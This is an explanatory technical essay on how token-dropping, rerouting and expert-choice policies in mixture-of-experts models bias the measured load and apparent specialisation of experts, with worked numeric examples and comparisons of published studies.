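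### Why a low average can hide a large loss

A model-wide drop rate averages over experts, layers and inputs, but all the drops may come from one expert in one layer on one kind of input. For example, a layer with 128 experts, top-1 routing, a capacity factor of 1.25 and groups of 12,800 tokens has a mean load of 100 tokens per expert and a capacity of 125. Suppose that in one group, the router sends 250 tokens from a long passage of source code to expert 9. It spreads the other 12,550 tokens evenly over the remaining 127 experts, about 99 each, so they all fit. The layer drops 125 tokens, or 0.98 per cent of the group, and these are half the tokens routed to expert 9.

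Now add nine groups without any code, in each of which 100 tokens choose expert 9 and no expert overflows. Suppose also that the model has 11 more layers of this kind, which drop nothing. The same 125 tokens then produce very different rates:

| Averaged over | Drop rate |
|---|---|
| Expert 9, group with code | 50% |
| The layer, group with code | 0.98% |
| The layer, all ten groups | 0.10% |
| All 12 layers, all ten groups | 0.008% |

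Across the ten groups, code makes up 22 per cent of the tokens the router assigned to expert 9 (250 of 1,150) but 12 per cent of the tokens the expert processed (125 of 1,025). The last row of the table alone does not reveal this difference.

The overall rate does limit how much one expert can lose. Write F for the capacity factor. If all the drops in a group come from one expert, the excess is E·D times the mean load, on top of the F times the mean load that the expert processed. The largest share of its chosen set that it can lose is therefore

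$$d_{\max} = \frac{E\,D}{F + E\,D}$$

With D at 1 per cent and F at 1.25, the formula gives 6 per cent for a layer of 8 experts, 51 per cent for 128 and 67 per cent for 256. The same average drop rate is therefore much less reassuring in a model with many small experts. The formula applies to one group at a time, because drops across several groups can also be concentrated in a few of them.

Measurements on recent models suggest that such concentration is common. *From Score Distributions to Balance* (2025) reports that experts still receive uneven loads at inference despite balancing during training. In *Capacity-Aware Inference*, the busiest experts measured received more than seven times the mean load in OLMoE and more than five times in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but less than three times in Mixtral and Qwen1.5-MoE, which started from dense models. At capacity factor F, an expert with r times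 the mean load loses a share 1 − F/r of the tokens routed to it. With a factor of 2.0, an expert at seven times the mean would lose 71 per cent, far more than the 12 per cent that OLMoE-Instruct lost overall.

Figures for whole devices are easier to find than figures for single experts, but they average over every expert on the device. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models*, ran a 16-billion-parameter model with token-choice routing on eight GPUs. One GPU used 70.3 GB of memory and the others used about 58 to 64 GB. This gap shows that the loads were uneven, but any of the eight GPUs could have held an overloaded expert whose load was offset by lightly loaded experts on the same GPU.

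## Which tokens are dropped when places go in order of arrival?

GShard and Switch fill an expert's places in the order tokens appear in the group, so an overloaded expert drops the later tokens routed to it. Under top-1 routing, how early an expert fills depends on the share of tokens routed to it and the capacity factor.

### Where a busy expert fills up

Take a group of N tokens and an expert whose load is r times the mean. If the tokens that choose it are spread evenly through the group, then tr/E of the first t tokens choose it. With F again for the capacity factor, the expert has FN/E places, and it is full when the two quantities are equal:

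$$\frac{t}{N} = \frac{F}{r}$$

The expert processes every token that chooses it before this cut-off and drops the rest. With r = 2.5 and F = 1.25, it reaches capacity halfway through the group and drops half of the tokens that chose it. An expert with r below F never fills. *Routers in Vision Mixture of Experts* (2024) warns that, without a balancing loss, popular experts may drop most of the tokens that chose them. By this formula, an expert does so once its r exceeds 2F.

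Real arrivals are less regular, so the cut-off is less sharp. In the earlier example of 4,096 tokens and 64 experts with 80 places each, if r = 2.5 and tokens choose independently, the expert fills at around token 2,048, with a standard deviation of about 225 tokens. It admits nearly every token that chooses it before token 1,600 and almost none after token 2,500. It never drops any of the first 80 tokens in the group, because it has 80 places.

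### An apparent specialist in openings

Suppose that each group is one conversation of 2,048 tokens, and the first 256 are a system prompt, the instructions that a developer puts at the start of every conversation. An expert that tokens choose equally often at every position has 12.5 per cent system-prompt tokens in its chosen set. Their share of its processed set depends on how popular the expert is (here F = 1.25):

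| Load relative to the mean (r) | Expert full after | Chosen set lost | System prompt's share of processed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | never | 0% | 12.5% |
| 1.5 | 83% of the group | 17% | 15% |
| 2.5 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| 11 | 11% | 89% | 100% |

As long as the system prompt ends before the cut-off, its share of the tokens the expert processes grows by a factor of r/F. The last row uses the most extreme load that Gale and colleagues mention. That expert fills at around token 233, inside the system prompt. An analyst who looked only at the tokens it processed would call it a system-prompt expert, even though its router scores are no higher for system-prompt tokens than for others.

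Licence notices and import statements in source code would be over-represented in the same way, as would titles and opening sentences in articles. There would be too few sign-offs, reference lists and closing brackets from the ends of files. Because the bias grows with r, the busiest experts appear to specialise the most in text from the start of documents.

An early run of one kind of token can also crowd out other kinds. *OpenMoE* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a study of a family of open language models, gives the example of an expert that tends to receive newlines. If a sequence starts with many newlines, they fill the expert, and other tokens routed to it later are dropped. If newlines at the top of a file take 60 of an expert's 80 places, at least 75 per cent of the tokens it processes will be newlines, whatever the rest of the file contains.

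### How the layout of the group changes the pattern

The cut-off depends on a token's position in the group, which may differ from its position in its sequence. For example, if a group of 4,096 tokens holds four sequences of 1,024 laid end to end, the expert with r = 2.5 and F = 1.25 fills at the end of the second sequence. It processes all the tokens routed to it from the first two sequences and none from the last two. A plot of drop rate against position in the sequence is then a flat line at 50 per cent, even though the order of arrival determines every drop.

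| Layout of the group | What the expert loses | Drop rate by position in the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| One sequence | The second half of the sequence | 0% in the first half, 100% in the second |
| Four sequences, end to end | The third and fourth sequences | 50% throughout |
| Four sequences, interleaved token by token | The second half of every sequence | 0% in the first half, 100% in the second |

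The drop rate can rise slightly with position in a sequence, because the cut-off can fall in the middle of one. When n similar sequences are placed end to end, only the one containing the cut-off keeps its earlier tokens and loses its later ones, so the drop rate rises by at most 1/n from the start of a sequence to its end. For 32 sequences, that is about 3 percentage points.

*Scalable and Efficient MoE Training for Multitask Multilingual Models* (2021) states that the ends of sequences supply less training signal than the beginnings. According to the paper, selecting tokens within a group addresses the bias towards the beginnings of sentences but leaves a bias towards the beginning of the group. Its remedy, Random Token Selection, assigns places in random order, so a token's chance of admission depends on its expert's popularity rather than the token's position.

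Averaging over many groups can even out the bias against whole sequences, but not the bias against late positions within a sequence. In *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts*, Riquelme, Puigcerver and colleagues (2021) trained image models in which each token represents a patch of an image. They note that the images in a batch come in random order, while the patches within an image keep a fixed order. If a group holds many images end to end, different images come last each time, and the losses roughly even out over the dataset. With one image per group, the same patches come last every time, so averaging doesn't help. The same holds for text, although a data loader that sorts documents by source or length would make the bias against whole sequences permanent too.

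When prompts are placed end to end in a group, whether a token is dropped also depends on unrelated text earlier in the group. An expert may process every token routed to it from a prompt at the front and none from an identical prompt at the back. An analyst who runs the prompt by itself will see only the first case.

### The Drop-towards-the-End study

Xue and colleagues measured how the drop rate changes along a sequence. Their 8-billion-parameter model was trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens with a balancing loss. Each mixture-of-experts layer has 32 experts with top-2 routing, plus a feed-forward network that processes every token.

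Xue and colleagues compared token dropping on four datasets. The model dropped only a small proportion of tokens, even after position 1,500, on RedPajama, a general training corpus, and The Stack, a collection of source code, both of which were part of its training data. It dropped a large proportion, mostly late in the sequence, on translated TED talks in 12 languages and on MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations. They call this pattern "Drop-towards-the-End". The plots for these four datasets in *OpenMoE* have a vertical scale that runs to 35 per cent, which gives a rough ceiling for the proportion dropped at the worst positions.

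Their explanation is that routing, which mostly follows token identity, settles early in training. The balancing loss evens out expert loads for the mix of tokens in the training data, and a different mix overloads some experts. The results on the four datasets fit this explanation, but the datasets differ greatly in size. The multilingual sample has about a million tokens, enough for nearly 500 full sequences. The MT-Bench sample has about 40,000, so at most 19 sequences could reach position 2,048, and the drop rates there are noisy.

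Xue and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 58,000 conversations, averaging 1.8 turns each, and found no significant difference in the pattern of dropped tokens. They take this as further evidence that routing settles early in training. But this was one fairly small fine-tuning run, and the fine-tuned model in *ST-MoE* dropped very few tokens, though it had plenty of spare capacity in evaluation. The scale on the plot for the fine-tuning test runs to 50 per cent instead of 35, so the test may not use the same text as the first plot.

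Xue and colleagues also suggest that dropping probably explains why OpenMoE's chat model did worse on the second turn of MT-Bench, where its average score fell from 4.69 to 3.26. The evidence for this is weak, because TinyLLaMA, a dense model with no experts and therefore no drops, fell further on the same test, from 4.08 to 2.54. OpenLLaMA, also dense, fell about half as much as OpenMoE, from 4.36 to 3.62.

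The paper doesn't state the capacity factor or how the code formed groups. Under the 1/n limit for sequences laid end to end, the drop rate could rise by 30 percentage points only if a group held three sequences or fewer. The rise therefore suggests that each group held one sequence or very few, or that the code interleaved sequences. A model with the same router and large end-to-end groups could drop as many tokens without showing any Drop-towards-the-End.

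### Imposing a cap on Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE

Mixtral-8×7B and DeepSeek-MoE-16B do not drop tokens, so Xue and colleagues added a dropping mechanism to both and ran them on RedPajama and MT-Bench text. They plotted roughly the first 1,000 positions, and both models dropped clearly more tokens late in the sequence. The scales of the plots run to 70 per cent for Mixtral and 60 per cent for DeepSeek-MoE.

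Xue and colleagues conclude that Drop-towards-the-End is an issue for all these models. The losses come late in the group because of the dropping policy. When places go in order of arrival, an expert that fills up drops the tokens that arrive afterwards. The Token Drop code in *Capacity-Aware Inference* instead keeps the tokens with the highest router scores for each expert, so a token's position in the group has no direct effect.

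The test's new information is how much the two models dropped, which depends on a capacity factor that the paper doesn't give. Drop rates can also be high at the end of a sequence without severe imbalance. At a fraction s of the way through a group, every expert with more than F/s times the mean load is full, where F is the capacity factor, and the layer drops every token that chooses one of those experts. Suppose that half of a layer's experts have 1.2 times the mean load, the other half have 0.8 times, and the capacity factor is 1.0. The layer drops nothing for the first 83 per cent of the group. Then the busier experts all fill at about the same time, and the layer drops 60 per cent of the remaining tokens. The average over the whole group is only 10 per cent.

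### Could drops explain preferences for positions?

Xue and colleagues also plotted which experts the model uses at different positions. They compared seven positions from 256 to 1,792, spaced 256 apart, and four consecutive ones, 256 to 259. The model used experts somewhat more at some positions than at others, and it tended to use similar experts at consecutive positions.

If the plots count processed tokens, dropping could produce both findings. A busy expert's share would fall to zero after its cut-off and the shares of experts with room left would rise, so late positions would seem to be routed more often to the quieter experts. Positions 256 and 259 would look alike because they fall on the same side of nearly every cut-off. If the plots count the router's choices, drops in that layer don't affect them. The paper's phrase "ratio of tokens routed to" each expert could mean either.

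Xue and colleagues explain that routers act on token representations, which come from token and position embeddings. But OpenMoE uses rotary position embeddings, which enter through the attention calculation instead of being added to each token's vector, so its router gets no direct position signal. An effect of position therefore needs another explanation, and dropping is one possibility. The router can also pick up position indirectly, through attention or because documents tend to open and close with different material.

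The drop rate at each position limits how much dropping could explain. If the layer drops 5 per cent of assignments at a position, each expert's share of the processed tokens can differ from its share of the chosen tokens by at most 5 percentage points. That limit is tight for the distribution as a whole, but it is larger than an even share among 32 experts, which is 3.1 per cent. On RedPajama, where drops were few, the broad pattern would survive, but one busy expert could still disappear from the late positions. On MT-Bench, drops could change the whole pattern. The text doesn't specify which dataset the position plots used.

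### Second choices come after all first choices

In top-2 routing, the order also depends on whether an expert is a token's first or second choice. GShard's algorithm places every first choice in a group before any second choice, and Riquelme and colleagues follow the same rule in all their routing algorithms. The first token's second choice is therefore placed after the last token's first choice.

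Let a·N/E be the number of first choices that an expert receives in a group, and b·N/E the number of second choices. Its capacity is 2F·N/E. If a is below 2F, the expert admits every first choice and has (2F − a)·N/E places left. If the second choices need more than that, they fill the remaining places after a fraction

$$\frac{2F - a}{b}$$

of the second pass. With a = b = 2 and F = 1.25, the expert has twice the mean load. It admits all its first choices but only the quarter of its second choices that come earliest in the group. First choices make up half of its chosen set and 80 per cent of its processed set. At a capacity factor of 1.05, which Riquelme and colleagues used by default for pre-training, it would admit only 5 per cent of its second choices. If a is above 2F, the expert admits no second choices at all, and the first choices have a cut-off of their own at 2F/a.

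The expert still loses 1 − F/r of its tokens, or 37.5 per cent at F = 1.25, but now all of them are second choices. A plot by position would show no bias in first choices, but no second choices after the first quarter of the group. The surviving tokens also overstate how strongly the router prefers this expert, because most of the tokens for which it ranked another expert higher are missing.

Co-activation tables lose these pairs. Let A and B be two busy experts like the one above, and C and D two experts with plenty of room. In the next table, 200 tokens choose each pair, half of them in each order, spread evenly through the group:

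| Pair | Tokens that chose both | Tokens processed by both |
|---|---|---|
| C and D | 200 | 200 |
| A and C | 200 | 125 |
| A and B | 200 | 50 |

When A is the first choice and C the second, both process all 100 tokens. When C is first and A second, A processes only 25. When A and B are paired, the second choice is always busy, so only 25 tokens reach both experts in each order. The router chose all three combinations equally often, but a table of processed tokens makes A and B look rarely paired. The 50 tokens that reach both A and B also come from the first quarter of the group, so a study of the contexts in which the two are combined would mainly sample the openings of texts.

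The random draw in Lepikhin and colleagues' algorithm also removes second choices, even when the expert has room. If half of the draws succeed for every pair, the number of tokens sent to both C and D falls from 200 to 100 without any overflow. Unlike drops caused by full experts, these losses affect early and late positions equally and don't depend on how busy the expert is.

The two mechanisms also interact. In the Mesh TensorFlow version, when the random draw removes half the second choices, A's remaining places can last until halfway through the second pass instead of a quarter of the way. A still admits 25 per cent of its original second choices, but they come from a longer stretch of the group and have larger gate values on average. In the algorithm as printed, failed draws also count towards capacity, so A stops admitting second choices after a quarter of the pass and admits only 12.5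 per cent of them.

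## What changes when places go by router score, or dropped tokens are sent elsewhere?

A layer can fill an expert's places in order of arrival, by highest gate value, or at random, or it can send the overflow to another expert. Under each rule, an expert processes a different set of tokens, even when the router's choices stay the same. In the 16-token example, the router chose expert A, which has room for four tokens, for four newlines with gate values of 0.50 to 0.60 and four equals signs with values of 0.75 to 0.90. With places filled in order of arrival, expert A processed three newlines and one equals sign.

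### Batch Prioritized Routing

Riquelme and colleagues devised Batch Prioritized Routing for their image models. The layer sorts all the tokens in the batch by a priority score, which is each token's highest gate value for any expert. It still assigns all first-choice experts before second choices, but within each pass it takes the tokens in sorted order. The sum of a token's top-k gate values worked equally well as a score, and a separately trained scoring function did no better.

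Under top-1 routing, a token's highest gate value is the one for the expert it chose, so a full expert keeps the tokens with the highest gate values. Expert A keeps all four equals signs and drops all four newlines. Equals signs make up 100 per cent of its processed set, compared with 50 per cent of its chosen set and 25 per cent of its processed set when places go in order of arrival. The average gate value rises from 0.68 in the chosen set to 0.83 in the processed set. An analyst who saw only the processed tokens would conclude that the router sends A only equals signs, with very high confidence.

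The example is extreme because every equals sign scores higher than every newline. A much smaller difference has a similar effect if the expert is busy enough. Suppose that half of an expert's chosen set is newlines, with gate values spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.8, and half is equals signs, with values spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.9:

| Share of chosen set kept | Lowest gate value kept | Newlines admitted | Equals signs admitted | Equals signs' share of processed set |
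|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 0.65 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 12.5% | 37.5% | 75% |
| 12.5% | 0.80 | 0% | 25% | 100% |

A busy expert can keep only a fraction F/r of the tokens routed to it. When places are filled in order of arrival, this fraction determines how far into the group the expert fills up, but when they are filled by router score, it determines how high a gate value a token needs. Under score order, the busiest experts therefore keep only their highest-scoring tokens and look the most specialised, whatever the router's preferences.

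Second choices work differently, because a token's priority depends on its highest gate value, not its gate value for the expert being filled. Riquelme and colleagues give the example of one token with gate values of 0.7 and 0.2 and another with 0.5 and 0.4. The algorithm ranks the first token's second choice ahead of the other's, so if both second choices are the same expert and it has one place left, the algorithm admits the token with a gate value of 0.2 and drops the one with 0.4. Gate values sum to one, so a token with 0.9 for its first choice can have at most 0.1 for its second. The second-choice tokens that a busy expert accepts therefore tend to be ones it has little influence on, whereas GShard's random draw favours second choices with large gate values. Riquelme and colleagues also describe a version that sorts individual assignments, which would admit the 0.4 before the 0.2, but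 they did not test it.

A related algorithm in the same paper, skip-patch, discards a fixed share of the lowest-scoring tokens before it fills any expert. It drops these tokens even if their experts have room, so even experts with spare capacity seem purer than the sets of tokens the router chose for them.

### Image models that skip most of their patches

Riquelme and colleagues designed Batch Prioritized Routing to save computation. They set the capacity factor well below 1.0, which forces the experts to drop tokens, and relied on the sorting to drop the least useful image patches.

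They tested this on V-MoE-H/14, a large model with top-2 routing, and compared it with a dense model of the same family. At a capacity factor of 0.5, the mixture-of-experts model used as much computation at inference as the dense model, and named a correct label for 59.4 per cent of images from the JFT-300M dataset, compared with 56.7 per cent for the dense model. At its normal capacity factor of 1.05, it reached 60.6 per cent but used 36 per cent more computation than the dense model.

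Across several models, a capacity factor of 0.15 was usually enough to match the dense model on this measure. With k = 2, that setting leaves 0.3 places per patch, so the layer drops at least 85 per cent of assignments, and at least 70 per cent of patches reach no expert. At such low capacities, filling places in order of arrival reduced accuracy steeply.

These models were trained with places filled in order of arrival and used the sorting only at inference, so their experts had learned from a broader range of gate values than they processed in the test. In the running example, A could have trained on many newlines and still process none at inference. If a model is instead trained with Batch Prioritized Routing from the start, and newlines always lose their places to equals signs, A never learns from newlines. "A processes equals signs" then correctly describes what A learned, even though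 the router also sends it newlines. Riquelme and colleagues trained smaller models this way and matched dense models with about 20 per cent less training computation.

Riquelme and colleagues caution that router outputs mainly encode how well a token and an expert match, not how much the token matters for classifying the image, so the surviving patches may not be the most important ones. They do suggest that a model can drop most background patches, and they illustrate the method with pictures that blank out the patches dropped in the first expert layer. Good results at low capacity don't show that the dropped patches were unimportant, because an assignment with a low gate value adds little to the layer's output, whatever the patch contains.

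The ranking is also least reliable in the early layers, which are the ones shown in the pictures. Riquelme and colleagues found that gate values there were usually low and that the router seemed to score experts fairly similarly. The small amount of noise they add to the router's scores changed about 15 per cent of routing decisions in earlier layers, compared with 2 to 3 per cent in deeper ones.

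When places go by router score, whether a token gets one still depends on the rest of its group. If the four equals signs had been in another group, A would have processed all four newlines. In a language model, a later token with a high gate value can take a place from an earlier one. Routing statistics from a complete text may therefore differ from those collected while the model writes the same text one token at a time, because the later tokens don't exist yet.

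### Four dropping rules on one language model

*Capacity-Aware Inference* directly compares dropping policies by imposing capacity limits on OLMoE at inference and averaging its accuracy over eight benchmarks. Without a limit, the average was 64.0. The "score" rule in this test ranks tokens by their gate value for the expert in question, so first choices get no priority over second choices.

| Tokens that a full expert keeps | Factor 2.0 | Factor 1.5 | Factor 1.0 |
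|---|---|---|---|
| The earliest | 60.8 | 55.1 | 51.8 |
| The latest | 60.8 | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| A random selection | 61.3 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Those with the highest gate values | 64.0 | 63.1 | 61.1 |

The differences within a column come mainly from which assignments the model loses, not how many, and they exceed nine points at a capacity factor of 1.0. The drop rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how much harm dropping does. Keeping the earliest tokens was no better than keeping the latest, so early tokens were not more valuable on these benchmarks.

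On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, the rule that keeps the earliest tokens scored 54.0 at a capacity factor of 1.5 but 58.0 at the tighter factor of 1.0, which looks odd. HellaSwag accounts for more than half of the gap between that rule and random selection at 1.5. The advantage of score order doesn't depend on HellaSwag, since at 1.5 score order also beats keeping the earliest tokens by about six points on the other seven benchmarks.

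The rule that gives the best accuracy can still give a misleading picture of an expert. In the 16-token example, keeping the latest tokens leaves expert A with one newline and three equals signs, and keeping the tokens with the highest gate values leaves it with four equals signs. Of the four rules, only random selection preserves the even split on average.

Random selection adds noise instead. The number of newlines among A's four processed tokens has a standard deviation of 0.76, or 19 percentage points of the processed set. Across 100 groups like this one, with independent draws, the standard deviation of the overall share would be 1.9 points. More data reduces this error but not the bias of score order, which drops the newlines in every group. The noise affects rare kinds of token most. If only one of A's eight tokens were a colon, it would be dropped in half of all draws, and an analyst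 who ran the same text twice could get two different lists of the tokens A processed.

In the paper's code, logging `cap_mask` would overcount the tokens processed by experts with spare places. The code first sets each token's scores to zero for the experts the router didn't choose, and `cap_mask` then marks the C highest-scoring tokens for each expert. If an expert has spare places, `cap_mask` also marks tokens the router didn't assign to it. In the 16-token example, it would mark four tokens for D, although the router assigned D only one. The processed set is in `final_map`, which combines this mask with the router's choices.

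### How much the limits cost OLMoE and Mixtral

*Capacity-Aware Inference* also tested instruction-tuned versions of the models on nine benchmarks, with places assigned by router score. OLMoE-Instruct averaged 63.5 without a limit and 62.3 at a capacity factor of 2.0, where it dropped about 12 per cent of its load. Mixtral-8×7B-Instruct fell from 74.3 to 73.8 at a factor of 1.5 and ran 1.87 times faster. Mixtral gained so much speed partly because each GPU held only one or two experts, so a single overloaded expert could delay the whole layer. With eight experts per GPU, as in OLMoE, limiting an overloaded expert removes a smaller share of the GPU's work.

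Losing a few tokens from lightly loaded experts did more harm than losing many from heavily loaded ones. When OLMoE-Instruct skipped the 10 per cent of experts with the lightest loads, it lost 2 per cent of its tokens, but its average score fell to 60.5. A load chart is therefore a poor guide to how much each expert matters.

A layer can also apply the limit to a whole device instead of to each expert. *Capacity-Aware Inference* tested this on Qwen3-MoE. With a device-level factor of 1.0, the model averaged 74.8 with a 1.31x speedup. With an expert-level factor of 1.5, it averaged 73.9 with a 1.23x speedup. Both runs also used a form of rerouting. Without any limit, the model averaged 75.6.

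Under a device-level limit, how many tokens an expert loses depends on which experts share its GPU. Suppose the four experts in the 16-token example sit on two devices, each with room for eight tokens. If A shares a device with D, the router sends nine tokens to the pair and the device drops one. If A shares with B, the router sends 12 and the device drops four, possibly including some of B's, even though B received exactly its even share. Moving experts between devices can therefore change which tokens are processed, even with the same router and text.

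### Dropping by kind of token

In models that handle both images and text, a dropping policy can favour one kind of token. *Capacity-Aware Inference* tested this on MolmoE, a version of OLMoE that takes images as input, at a capacity factor of 1.0. One typical query had 576 image tokens and 31 text tokens. Without a capacity limit, the model scored 1,358 on the perception part of MME, a benchmark of questions about images. Dropping image tokens first lowered the score to 1,347, dropping the tokens with the lowest gate values regardless of kind lowered it to 1,248, and dropping text tokens first lowered it to 1,114.

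Dropping image tokens first protects accuracy but, by design, distorts the counts in favour of text. If the router assigns 190 image tokens and 10 text tokens to an expert with 100 places, the expert processes 90 image tokens and all 10 text tokens. Text then makes up 10 per cent of the tokens processed, compared with 5 per cent of those assigned.

Accepting tokens in order of arrival can produce the opposite error, even without any rule about images. *MoE-LLaVA* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes a vision-language model that places all of an image's tokens before the text. If one such query filled a group and experts accepted tokens in order of arrival, the 190 image tokens would take all 100 of an expert's places, and the expert would process no text. It would look like an image specialist, but only because the image tokens came first.

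### No-Token-Left-Behind

When one expert overflows under top-1 routing at a capacity factor of at least 1.0, another must have room. Fedus and colleagues therefore tried No-Token-Left-Behind, which first routes tokens as Switch normally does, then sends each token that did not fit to the expert with its second-highest gate value. Some tokens may overflow again, and the layer can repeat the second step until it has placed almost every token.

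In the 16-token example, the tokens that A refuses in order of arrival are one newline and three equals signs. Suppose that D is the second choice of all four. D has three empty places, so it takes the newline and the first two equals signs. If the last equals sign has C as its third choice, it gets C's one empty place. The loads then look very different:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
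| Tokens that chose the expert | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Processed, without rerouting | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Processed, with rerouting | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Processed tokens that were A's overflow | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The layer drops nothing and the load is even, yet a quarter of the tokens went to an expert that was not their first choice. Three-quarters of the tokens D processes are overflow from A. D processes two equals signs and A only one, so D looks more like the equals-sign expert than A does. This distortion differs from that of dropping, which can only remove tokens from an expert's set.

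The admission-rate formula needs an extra term for D. If v_u is the number of tokens of kind u that arrived by rerouting, the count for that kind becomes

$$m_u = a_u\,n_u + v_u$$

For a quiet expert, v_u can be larger than the first term, and v_u reflects which tokens the router chose for the expert's overloaded neighbours. Weighting tokens by their gate values reduces the effect if the layer uses the gate value for the new expert. The three tokens sent to D had gate values of 0.52, 0.85 and 0.80 for A, so their values for D can't exceed 0.48, 0.15 and 0.20.

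Fedus and colleagues had hoped that rerouting would improve performance and make training more stable, but they found no benefit. They suspect that once the network has learned to associate certain tokens with certain experts, sending a token to its second-ranked expert could hurt performance. The result only weakly supports that explanation, because their models typically dropped under 1 per cent of tokens. Rerouting therefore affected few tokens, and a small benefit would have been hard to detect.

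### Filling quiet experts with local tokens

*Capacity-Aware Inference* revisits the idea with Expanded Drop, which considers all the alternatives at once because repeated rounds of rerouting are slow. Each token is a candidate for its usual top-k experts and for every expert on the GPU that already holds the token. Each expert then keeps its highest-scoring candidates, up to its capacity. A token that keeps its original experts can still gain extra ones.

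OLMoE-Instruct recovered most of its loss, scoring 63.2, up from 62.3 when the layer only dropped tokens. Mixtral scored 74.5, slightly above its result without any limit. This suggests that an alternative expert can be useful when many tokens overflow. The study also found that gate values decline gradually from one rank to the next, so an expert just outside a token's top k is often nearly as good a match as the last one inside. This is less certain with top-1 routing, where an equals sign with a gate value of 0.90 for expert A has at most 0.10 for any other expert.

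The extra tokens make it hard to interpret what an underused expert processes, because those tokens come only from text on the expert's own GPU. If that GPU receives mostly source code, its underused experts will fill up with code tokens that the router had not assigned to them, whereas the same experts on a different GPU would fill up with other text.

The code printed in *Capacity-Aware Inference* allows the extra candidates to change which tokens an overloaded expert processes, although the paper says they don't. Suppose expert A has one place and two tokens chose it, with gate values of 0.40 and 0.35. A third token on A's GPU chose expert B with a gate value of 0.50, but its gate value for A is 0.45. It outscores both tokens that chose A and takes the place.

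If all four experts in the 16-token example share one GPU, every token is a candidate for every expert. Each expert then takes the four tokens with the highest gate values for it, a rule known as expert choice.

### When experts choose the tokens

Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Mixture-of-Experts with Expert Choice Routing*, made this rule the basis of training as well. They had observed over-capacity ratios of 20 to 40 per cent for some experts when tokens did the choosing. In their method, the router computes the same table of gate values, with one row per token and one column per expert. The layer picks the highest values in each column instead of each row. With n tokens, e experts and a capacity factor c, every expert takes

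$$\frac{n \times c}{e}$$

tokens, so c is the average number of experts per token. The load is always even, and training needs no balancing loss. With c = 2, the method reached the same perplexity as GShard's top-2 routing in less than half the training steps.

With c = 1 in the 16-token example, A takes the four equals signs. A token whose highest gate value is for another expert must have a gate value below 0.5 for A, so it can't displace them. A's four newlines may go to other experts or to none. D takes four tokens, although only one of the 16 has its highest gate value for D.

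"Chosen" therefore has a different meaning here, because each expert picks its own tokens and processes exactly those tokens. An analyst can still find each token's highest-scoring expert from its row of gate values, but the layer doesn't use that ranking. Statistics from the two kinds of routing are not comparable, even if papers report both as "tokens per expert".

The number of tokens per expert also carries no information, because the formula fixes it in advance. The number of experts per token varies instead. In a model with 64 experts and c = 2, Zhou and colleagues found that most tokens went to one or two experts, 23 per cent went to three or four, and about 3 per cent went to more than four. These figures imply that fewer than about 24 per cent went to none. Combining all the experts' sets doesn't reproduce the mix of tokens in the text, because it leaves out the unpicked tokens and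 counts popular ones several times.

A fixed quota makes an expert's apparent speciality depend on the contents of the batch. Suppose that a batch has 6,400 tokens, 64 experts and c = 1, so each expert takes 100 tokens, and that one expert always scores French tokens above all others:

| French tokens in the batch | French tokens the expert takes | French share of its set |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 25% |
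| 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100% |

The expert looks like a generalist in the first batch and a French specialist in the other two, although the router is the same in all three. In the last batch it also takes only a tenth of the French tokens, so an analyst might conclude that most French tokens go to other experts.

Zhou and colleagues note that their implementation may not suit text generation directly, because its selection uses both past and future tokens. They suggest putting tokens from the same sequence into separate groups. Statistics collected on complete texts may therefore not apply to a version adapted for generation.

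### Balanced assignment

BASE layers (Lewis, Bhosale and colleagues, 2021) also fix the number of tokens each expert receives. Zhou and colleagues describe the method as solving a linear assignment problem that maximises the total affinity between tokens and experts while giving every expert the same number of tokens. If each token goes to exactly one expert, none is left out.

In the 16-token example, at least four of the tokens that score highest for A would again have to go to other experts. Which tokens move depends on their affinities for those experts as well as for A. Suppose that gate values are the affinities and that one of two tokens must move from A to D. An equals sign has 0.75 for A and 0.24 for D, so moving it lowers total affinity by 0.51. A newline has 0.60 for A and 0.02 for D, so moving it lowers the total by 0.58. The equals sign therefore moves, even though it has the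 higher gate value for A. As a result, A's final set over-represents tokens with no good alternative among the experts that have room.

The next table compares the policies and shows expert A's contents where the example determines them. For Expanded Drop, it assumes that all four experts share one GPU.

| Policy | What A processes | Main bias in the processed sets |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 3 newlines, 1 equals sign | Too many tokens from early in the group |
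| Reverse order | 1 newline, 3 equals signs | Too many tokens from late in the group |
| Random order | 2 of each on average | No expected bias within a group, but more noise |
| Score order, first choices | 4 equals signs | Too many tokens with high gate values |
| Batch Prioritized Routing, second choices | No second choices in the example | Too many tokens with a strong first choice, and so often a low gate value for this expert |
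| Limit per device | Depends on A's neighbours | Losses vary with the placement of experts |
| Image tokens dropped first | No image tokens in the example | Too much text |
| No-Token-Left-Behind | 3 newlines, 1 equals sign | Quiet experts take on the overflow of busy ones |
| Expanded Drop | 4 equals signs | Quiet experts fill up with text from their own GPU |
| Expert choice | 4 equals signs | Equal set sizes; some tokens counted several times and others never |
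| Balanced assignment | 4 tokens, depending on the alternatives | Too many tokens that match no other available expert |

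## What changes when no token is dropped?

A dropless layer processes every assignment the router makes, so an expert's chosen and processed sets are the same. In the 16-token example, expert A processes all eight tokens the router assigned to it, four newlines and four equals signs. This is hard to do efficiently because the usual way of running many experts in parallel requires each of them to have the same number of tokens.

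### Why the usual method needs equal loads

A typical expert multiplies its tokens' vectors by one weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second weight matrix. If n_i tokens go to expert i, its first product has n_i rows. Running the experts one after another would use a GPU poorly because each product is small. Most earlier systems therefore relied on batched matrix multiplication, which computes many products at once but requires them all to have the same shape. As Gale and colleagues explain, top-k routing does not guarantee that the n_i are equal, so the software has to trim or pad every expert's tokens to a common number, the capacity.

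The padding wastes network bandwidth and memory as well as computation. *X-MoE* (2025), which describes a training system for supercomputers, points out that devices in systems that use padding exchange whole buffers, including the zeros.

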